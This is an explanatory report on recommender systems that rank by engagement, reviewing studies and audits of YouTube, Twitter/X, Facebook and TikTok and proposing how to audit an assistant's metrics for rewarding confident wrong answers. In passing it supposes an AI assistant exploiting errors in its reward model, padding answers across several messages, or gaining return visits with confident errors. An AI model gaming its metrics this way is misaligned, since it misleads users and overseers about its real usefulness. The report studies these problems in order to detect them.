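A recommender system, or recommender, is a program that chooses which items, such as videos or posts, to show each user and in what order. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a typical one. The program gathers videos that might interest the user, narrows them down to about 1,000 with a lightweight model, and ranks those by how likely the user is to engage with them.

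Engaging can mean clicking, watching, liking, commenting or sharing, so the recommender has to combine several predictions. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They report that the core of the ranking is usually a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,P(\text{user takes action } k)$$

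The company chooses the weights $w_k$. If a click has weight 1 and a share has weight 5, a video with a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a share scores 0.4. It ranks below a video with a 20% chance of a click and a 6% chance of a share, which scores 0.5. Like the reward models used to train assistants, the formula has no term for whether the user gains anything.

Ranking by predicted engagement raises use. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, their time on the platforms fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. These figures don't show what people gained from the extra time they spent with the usual ranking.

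### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

Clickbait is a clear example of engagement without benefit. YouTube describes someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match in 2011. They click on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but it shows a fan talking about the match. They try another video, find another fan talking, and keep clicking until they find the footage. A recommender that measured success by clicks would count each of the disappointing videos as a success.

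In 2012, YouTube added watch time, a measure of how long people watch. Views immediately fell by 20%, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that retention rose in the long run. Watch time has a similar weakness, because people can regret videos they watched to the end. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommender for over a decade and wrote YouTube's account of it, admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company objected to the focus on watch time, and that YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time".

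YouTube now also asks users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

The length of a trial can determine whether low-quality content appears to raise or lower engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that demote clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues note that the trials companies use to decide on a launch typically run for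 one or two weeks, which would have favoured the worse content in both cases.

### A user with two selves

Longer trials help if users eventually turn away from what doesn't benefit them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why users might not. A party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips may want the host to refill it or to take it away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. Similarly, the platform in the paper's model tries to make users happy but can observe only how much they consume.

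In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as the user's real interest. An item is worth $v$ on average while the reflective self is still interested, and consuming it means giving up $W$, the value of what the user could have done instead. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. With probability $p$, an item draws in the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

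A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net benefit of $v-W$. The second lasts until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. It adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected session length and net benefit are

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

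If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't visit at all. The table shows some invented cases with $W = 1$.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | $v$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0 | 0.929 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 19 | 1 |
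| So tempting that the user stays away | 0.92 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 20 | 8 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one raises the user's benefit by 4 and the other lowers it by 4. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, sessions grow to 20 items, where the user's benefit is zero, and beyond that point the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

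A padded feed can raise engagement without tempting users, by spreading what they came for over more items, such as a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. An assistant could do the same by spreading an answer over several messages.

Engagement is a good guide to user benefit when no item is very tempting and all items are worth about the same. More tempting items can also be more valuable. If $v$ in the example is $2 + p$ instead of 2, so that value rises with temptation, the benefit grows from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at $p = 0.68$ and then falls. Some increase in temptation is then good for users, but a company that aimed for the longest session would go past that peak.

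Return visits are more informative than session length in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But they show only that a visit is worth more than nothing. The benefit can fall from 10 to 1 without this user visiting any less often. In practice, people with better alternatives would leave sooner, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for longer sessions from fewer users.

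The two-selves model also assumes that users know how much a visit is worth to them on average. Someone who believes a false answer overestimates the visit's value, and may return after reflection rather than on impulse. The model therefore explains overuse better than it explains why a confident error might keep users coming back.

### Inferring value from one telling signal

Some signals are better evidence of value than others, and they can conflict. Meta has found that users sometimes like a Facebook post and then ask to see fewer posts like it. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to infer what each signal indicates about value. They treat value as a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. They choose a rare signal that is strong evidence of value as an anchor and use it to interpret the others.

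They applied the method to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users about other people's tweets. The anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. If $A = 1$ means that the user pressed the button and $B$ is some other action, such as a reply, it follows that

$$P(V=1 \mid B) = 1 - \frac{P(A=1 \mid B)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0,\,B)}.$$

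The numerator, which is how often users press the button on notifications that they act on in a given way, is in the data. The denominator is how often they press it on the unwanted notifications in that group, and in the simplest case it is the same for every action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users value half of all notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 1% of notifications overall. They must then press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then 0.2/2, or 10%, of those were unwanted and the other 90% were valued.

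The real calculation is harder because users often open a notification before deciding that they don't want it. Suppose they press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they open and on 1.4% of all those they open. The simple method divides 1.4 by 2 and concludes that only 30% of opened notifications were valued. Dividing by the correct 4 gives 65%. Milli and colleagues therefore proceed in four steps:

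1. They draw a diagram of which actions depend on which others, for example that a user must open or click on a notification before replying.
2. They estimate how often users open or click on valued and unvalued notifications by comparing a set that Twitter sent at random with a set that its algorithm chose.
3. From this and the anchor, they calculate how often users press the button on unvalued notifications, separately for those they have and haven't opened or clicked on.
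4. They use these rates to work out what every other action implies about value.

When the diagram left out the link between opening or clicking and pressing the button, a click appeared to lower the chance that the user valued the notification from the assumed 50% to 32%. With the link included, a click raised that chance to 65%, watching a video to 77% and replying to 93%. This order is plausible, and it didn't require setting the weights by hand.

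The method works only if the anchor means what the designers think it means, however the user arrived at it. Milli and colleagues decided against using Twitter's "favourite" button as the anchor, because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. The second step, in which they assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those the algorithm chose, is weaker. If Twitter's algorithm had favoured clickbait, they would have counted the extra clicks as extra value, a risk they acknowledge. They checked whether the results made sense, but didn't compare them with what users said they valued.

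An assistant's thumbs-down button can't serve as the anchor for errors that users don't notice, because the method requires users to press it at different rates for good and bad items. To detect those errors, researchers would need an anchor based on feedback from someone who had checked the answer.

### Time that people would rather not spend

Economists have measured benefit without using the platforms' figures. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed a phone app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested two treatments, each on a random subset of the group.

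One treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override them on the spot. The limits were optional, but 78% of the people offered them set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. The whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. They probably wouldn't pay for limits unless they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

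The other treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Use today thus leads to more use later, so retention may partly reflect habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day (31%) if they had no problems with self-control. The estimate is more than double the 22-minute reduction they measured, because in the model overuse builds habits that cause further overuse. It also depends on who took part, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect.

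People can overuse an app and still benefit from it overall. In a later policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that poor self-control costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its users from $50 billion to over $300 billion in value. The payments for cutting use improved well-being slightly, mainly by helping people concentrate, but had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

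### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Researchers usually estimate a platform's value by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else stays on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this method overstates the benefit if a platform makes life worse for people who aren't on it. In 2023, they asked American college students to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations. The table gives the average answers of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

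| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| The student leaves after all other participants at their university have been asked to leave | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| All participants at their university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students had a reason to answer truthfully. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a student who had asked for less than the offer would receive the full offer for leaving. Asking for more than their true minimum therefore couldn't get students paid more, but it could make them miss an offer they would have accepted.

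In the last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. Users who preferred a world without the platform most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. Students still put a large positive value on map apps when asked about everyone giving those up, so distrust of technology in general doesn't explain the result.

A company can gain users by making things worse for non-users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, point to features that widen the divide between people with and without an account. Such features would raise engagement and retention even if the product didn't improve.

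The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the median user still wanted to be paid if everyone left. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. No mass departure took place, because it required two thirds of a university's students to sign up and too few did. Participants had estimated the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45%, so most didn't treat the question as purely hypothetical.

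This trap depends on other people using the product, so it probably matters less for an assistant that answers factual questions. But it shows that people can return to a product every day, and demand substantial payment to give it up, while wishing it didn't exist.

### Is asking people better than watching them?

Economists call the preferences that people's choices imply "revealed" and those they describe in words "stated". Surveys can measure stated preferences, but few people answer them, and those who do may differ from the rest. The missing answers are also hard to predict. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. A recommender that optimises such predictions may learn to exploit their errors, just as an assistant can exploit errors in a reward model.

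A small share of users often produces most clicks and likes, so they aren't a representative sample. Surveying randomly chosen users reduces that problem. The survey is also harder for outsiders to game, because people who want to promote a video can all press "like" but can't choose who gets the survey.

Surveys can pick up things that engagement misses. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked users how well videos matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as good matches, users agreed on only 48.3%. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a trial with over 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. So survey ratings and engagement don't always conflict, although a model trained on survey answers would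 be expected to improve survey ratings.

People's actual and ideal preferences conflicted in an experiment reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023). One recommender predicted which news articles people actually wanted to read, and another predicted which they would ideally want to read. The researchers compared the two for the 2,504 participants to whom the recommenders would have shown different articles.

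| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The title claims more than the experiment can show. People who say they would ideally read about personal finance may also say that such an article made them better off, whether or not they save any money. Enjoyment is also a benefit, and the article people actually wanted gave them more of it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's reflective preferences determine what benefits them, but someone who enjoys an evening of gossip videos could reasonably disagree.

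Choices can reveal real value, depending on the conditions under which people make them. The time limits and the payments to leave TikTok were choices too, but they revealed different preferences from daily use because people made them in advance or with an option that the app doesn't offer. A click shows what someone wants at that moment, from what is on the screen. Audits of live feeds would have to measure how far the two kinds of choice diverge on a particular platform.

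Neither method detects an error that the user believes. Goodrow notes that viewers may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. They might also choose those videos in advance and pay to keep them. YouTube therefore has trained evaluators judge the quality of videos on news and scientific topics, and the experts it consults on health include medical doctors. YouTube can override both clicks and survey responses.

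## What have audits of real recommender systems found?

Researchers have good evidence that ranking by engagement on Twitter (now X) shows people more angry and hostile political posts than they say they want. They know much less about whether any platform's users end up better or worse off. Most audits didn't measure this, and the rest asked broad questions about well-being, where changing someone's feed rarely changes their answers enough to detect.

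An audit studies what a live recommender shows real users or how it affects them. Auditors may compare the feed with a simpler one, ask users to judge the posts, change the feed at random, or analyse a company's own records.

### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

Audits usually compare a recommender's feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud et al., 2023) used this baseline to measure how much Twitter's algorithm raised or lowered the visibility of particular tweets. The algorithm cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88% and favoured emotional tweets. But people may want to see the most emotional tweets from the accounts they follow, so this comparison can't show whether the algorithm was serving users or exploiting them.

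In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore also asked users what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged the tweets from both feeds in random order. They reported the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported any hostility towards the other side and how the tweet left them feeling about that side.

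The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

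Twitter's own trials found that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But users wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than the latest ones, and they wanted the political tweets it chose less. For political tweets, the ranking therefore seems to have raised engagement by showing people things they would rather not see.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged the feeds at only one point in time. What people want to see is also an imperfect measure of what benefits them. Someone may prefer a false report that their party won an election to an accurate one that it lost.

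### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if they didn't. They kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's 20 or so tweets, breaking ties at random. The new feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking and made readers happier.

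The new feed was less hostile, almost entirely because it left out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Compared with the engagement ranking, it did not significantly change how users felt about either side.

When the researchers used hostility to break ties, instead of breaking them at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The original method's side effect might also be smaller on a real platform, which has far more than 20 tweets to choose from. About half of the tweets in this test came from the engagement ranking, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

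### Why people engage with posts they disagree with

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, compared X's ranking with users' general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In autumn 2024, they recruited 715 American users and recorded how important 19 values, such as tradition and caring, were to each person. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

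Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, and the algorithm tended to pick the posts that matched less well. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

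Replies may explain part of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore get more posts like it.

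The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. A mismatch in values also doesn't prove that users were worse off. Some people enjoy arguing, and readers may learn something from a post that expresses unfamiliar values.

### Quick and deliberate choices on Facebook

An algorithm that learns from clicks people make without thinking may pick up biases they wouldn't endorse. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in the laboratory and then on Facebook.

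In a laboratory experiment, participants chose between films recommended by strangers whose names suggested they belonged to the participant's own group or to another one. Some participants had to choose quickly. The researchers then trained a recommender on the choices. When trained on rushed choices, it ranked films recommended by the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place when trained on unhurried choices.

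In a second experiment, the participants' choices showed no statistically significant favouritism, but the recommender trained on them did. This can happen because ranking magnifies small differences. Suppose people choose 51% of the films recommended by their own group and 50% of the rest. The difference is hard to see in a few hundred choices. But if a recommender has no other information, it will put every film from the user's own group above every other film.

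Agan and colleagues compared Facebook's News Feed, where people react to posts quickly, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users said they considered the friend suggestions more carefully. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens, went through the first 60 items in their feed, and rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Interviewers recorded each poster's apparent race.

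The News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by others that the user wanted to see just as much. The researchers detected no gap in friend suggestions and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places. Among 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places. The Indian result for friend suggestions was too imprecise to rule out a gap of about 0.8 places.

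The gap in the News Feed looks like an error to users, since they did not say they preferred posts by people of their own race. But it is small, about one place in 60, and the audit didn't measure what users lost by it. Comparing the two features is weaker evidence that quick choices caused the gap, because the features differ in many other ways. The questions also differed, since for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not whether the user wanted them as a friend.

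These results also seem to conflict with the Twitter audit. Ranking by stated preference would show Facebook users more posts from other racial or religious groups, but it showed Twitter users fewer tweets from political opponents. Perhaps people deliberately avoid their opponents' posts, while the racial gap is mostly unintended.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The change reduced the time these users spent on the platforms but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

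The chronological feed was not clearly better for users. It contained more political content on both platforms, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But on Facebook it contained less uncivil content. The normal ranking uses signals of quality as well as predicted engagement, and switching it off removes both, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

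Five social scientists also raised concerns about the study's comparison feed in a September 2024 letter to *Science*, as Jackson (2024) recounts in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. After the election, Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the normal feed, which the control group was using. The study may therefore have made Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better at limiting misinformation than it was. The objection has less force against the finding on attitudes, but it shows how much an audit depends on knowing what the company changed during it.

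*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run without the platform's help. In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid people to use one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. This let them study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

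Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. So when an experiment finds that switching an algorithm off doesn't change attitudes, as Guess and colleagues did, the algorithm may still have influenced people earlier. A chronological feed may also reflect more than users' own choices, because the algorithm may have introduced them to some of the accounts they follow.

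A change in political opinion is not in itself a benefit or a harm to the user. The experiment's closest measure of benefit was life satisfaction, and neither switch affected it significantly. Engagement rose with no detectable gain in well-being. But Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. If the margin of error for life satisfaction was similar to that for engagement, which was about 0.11 either way, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

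### Changing the ranking from outside

Researchers can now test feed rankings other than a platform's own or a chronological one, using a browser extension that intercepts the platform's posts and rearranges them before the user sees them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) used this method on X for about a week to show people more or fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party.

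Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Showing people fewer hostile posts narrowed this gap by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Milli and colleagues note that it didn't reduce how often people liked or shared posts.

In a larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They assigned 9,386 Americans to one of these rankings or to the platforms' own for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the rankings came from a competition between research teams. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

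Averaged over all five rankings, the results differed by measure:

| Measure | Change compared with the platforms' own rankings |
|---|---|
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other party | 1.5 points smaller on a 100-point scale |
| Active time on Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Active time on Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
| Active time on X | 19 seconds a day more |
| Users' reports of their experiences on social media | 0.04 standard deviations worse |
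| Well-being and knowledge of the news | No significant change |

The increase in time spent on X suggests that its ranking wasn't already maximising that time, at least for these users. A platform may therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing engagement. But people reported slightly worse experiences overall, so the extra time on X doesn't mean they were enjoying themselves more.

Whether the ranking that added news was beneficial depends on the outcome used to judge it. It reduced polarisation more than the average ranking did, but it also had the largest negative effect on users' experiences. It was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news but had no significant effect on it.

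All these effects are small. They might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking everywhere, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones. A platform-wide change might also affect what people choose to post, which no experiment on individual users can measure.

### Do controls reveal what users want?

Few people use buttons such as "See less often", though these seem to offer a simpler way to find out what people value. At most of the platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, fewer than 10% of users adjusted their rankings in any way other than following accounts.

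Many people seem to keep whatever setting a company chooses for them, so leaving a setting alone doesn't mean that a user is satisfied with it. When Instagram's owner, Meta, let users hide the number of likes on posts, only 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. If people's settings simply revealed their preferences, the two figures would be about the same.

Controls may also fail to do what users expect. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted, even when they had controls. An audit therefore has to check what appears in the feed after someone uses a control. Some people also use controls to influence what others see, for instance by reporting an opponent's tweets.

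Despite these problems, the few signals that controls provide can be valuable. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth users' time by 3.3%, and reduced what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. The survey result is better evidence of benefit than a fall in clicks on the "X" would have been, because the survey measured something the model had not been trained to predict.

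### What companies can see from inside

Companies can run longer and larger trials than outsiders, but they usually run them to answer their own questions. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to improve it. The trials in which demoting clickbait eventually increased use are therefore good evidence that poor content can drive people away, but they don't show how much the remaining users benefited.

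Facebook has sometimes measured satisfaction and well-being as well as use. In 2018, it changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. With the new ranking, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction than in a group that kept the old one. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

Facebook's weights for different reactions have caused particular problems for political posts. A comment can express interest or outrage, but both get the same weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in which articles that drew more emotional reactions were also shared more, and the link was strongest for the "angry" reaction. Internal analyses at Facebook found that highly engaging posts on politics and health tended to be of low quality. In 2021, the company stopped using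 predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

Surveys are an alternative to engagement metrics. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it expected users to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world", and the posts with the widest reach scored worse than average. But former employees have claimed that Facebook chose this question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the answers are weaker independent evidence that those measures were right.

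Even with internal data, it is easy to misjudge how engagement relates to quality. Suppose 100 posts divide evenly into four groups: engaging and good, engaging and poor, dull and good, and dull and poor. Engagement and quality are then unrelated. If the ranking removes only the dull, poor posts, all of the dull posts left in the feed are good, but only half of the engaging ones are. Someone who studied only the feed would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse. Cunningham and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from posts that a ranking has already selected, although workshop participants believed that a real conflict between engagement and quality was common.

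### Legal audits in the European Union

Regulators can demand information that researchers can't get. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and to undergo an independent audit every year. Computer Weekly's *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law* explains that these risks include negative effects on children's mental health. The audits check whether a company has met its legal obligations, not whether its users benefit.

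In the main case on addictive design, the European Commission announced in February 2026 a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender among the features at issue. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users' physical and mental well-being. It argued that such features can put people into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use.

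In *Addictive design on online platforms*, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) describe the Commission's action against TikTok as the first enforcement action to focus on a platform's design instead of illegal content, data protection or competition. They also report that a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in March. The Commission's finding was not final, and TikTok had the right to examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to IT-Online.

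The Commission can decide whether TikTok assessed the risks properly without working out how much autoplay helps or harms the average user. To measure that help or harm, TikTok could turn autoplay off for a random group of users and, some weeks later, ask them and a comparison group whether they want it on or off. People might still favour the setting they were used to, as with Instagram's hidden likes, but comparing the two groups' answers would show how much familiarity affected them.

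### When can an audit tell benefit from gaming?

To distinguish user benefit from metric gaming, an audit needs a comparison feed and a measure of value that the ranking was not trained on. Without a comparison feed, the auditor can't know what users would have gained or lost under a different ranking. Comparing time spent isn't enough, because in the two-selves model a more useful feed and a more tempting one can lengthen sessions equally.

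The measure of value has to be independent because selection can raise a score through luck alone, as with the best of several versions tested on Arena. Suppose Twitter users had tossed a coin to decide whether they wanted each of 20 tweets. On average, they would have said yes to half. If a researcher kept ten tweets for each user, choosing those with a yes first, about 91% of the kept tweets would have a yes. If the users tossed the coin again for those ten, they would say yes to only half on average. Real answers contain much more information than coin tosses, but some of any improvement will still be luck.

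The Twitter audit meets both conditions, because the algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement and the researchers asked users what they wanted to see. But asking users what they want can't reveal errors they believe, so an audit also has to compare their beliefs with the facts. Stray and colleagues came closest by testing participants' knowledge of the news, and none of their five rankings significantly improved it.

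## How can an assistant's metrics be audited for this bias?

An auditor can take answers that differ only in how sure they sound and check which version scores higher on the metric. If the confident version of a wrong answer scores higher, the metric rewards confident errors. The auditor then has to find out whether this changes the assistant's behaviour, because a biased metric doesn't always produce a biased assistant. The five-step procedure below works for pairwise choices, thumbs ratings, public votes and reward models and, with more effort, for return visits.

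### Step 1: Build matched answers

The auditor starts with, say, 1,000 questions that have known answers, and prepares four replies per question: a right answer and a wrong one, each with and without a hedge. Using the same questions for right and wrong answers ensures that the wrong ones don't come mostly from harder questions. A fifth reply, "I don't know", lets the auditor separately compare answering with abstaining.

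Short replies are easy to match, as in the test by Fein and colleagues. In longer replies, a language model usually has to add or remove the doubt, and it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then tested whether the opening letter affected a reward model's score, which it should not. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would have wrongly suggested that the reward model penalized opening vowels.

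Their solution is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o changed the same review back to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. For hedging, the auditor would have a model add a hedge to a plain reply and then remove it again, and compare the two rewrites:

$$\text{confidence premium} = r(\text{hedge removed again}) - r(\text{hedge added})$$

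This is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

Rewriting twice cancels only the changes that a model makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. The difference in length remains, because a hedge always makes a reply longer. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise long answers, so the auditor still has to pad the plain version to match, for example with "The year that you asked about was 1957."

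Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores depend on the order of the answers and on the writing styles of particular language models. A single language model should therefore write every version, and the order within each pair should be random. An auditor also has to check that the rewrites still give the same answer.

### Step 2: Collect ratings or scores

The auditor next applies the metric to the matched answers under the company's usual conditions, so paid raters should have their normal instructions and time limits. Each rater should see only one pair per question, because someone who sees both "1950" and "1957" will realise that one is wrong. A company shouldn't plant false answers in its live product to see whether users like them, so thumbs ratings of the wrong answers have to come from volunteers who are told the correct answers afterwards.

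Measuring return visits normally requires a live trial, but some companies can predict them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Meta that estimates from a conversation and a reply whether the user will start a new session within six hours. An auditor could give the classifier matched answers, as with a reward model. This test would be worthwhile because Meta uses a system that includes the classifier to choose which model versions and standing instructions to try on users. A bias towards confident errors in the classifier could therefore affect the product before any user sees it.

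The auditor should test the whole system as well as the classifier. In 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests, the classifier alone confidently predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while the full system, which also uses features such as the models' relative capability, never did. Even an accurate prediction doesn't show that a reply was good. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the six-hour label can't show whether users return because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't.

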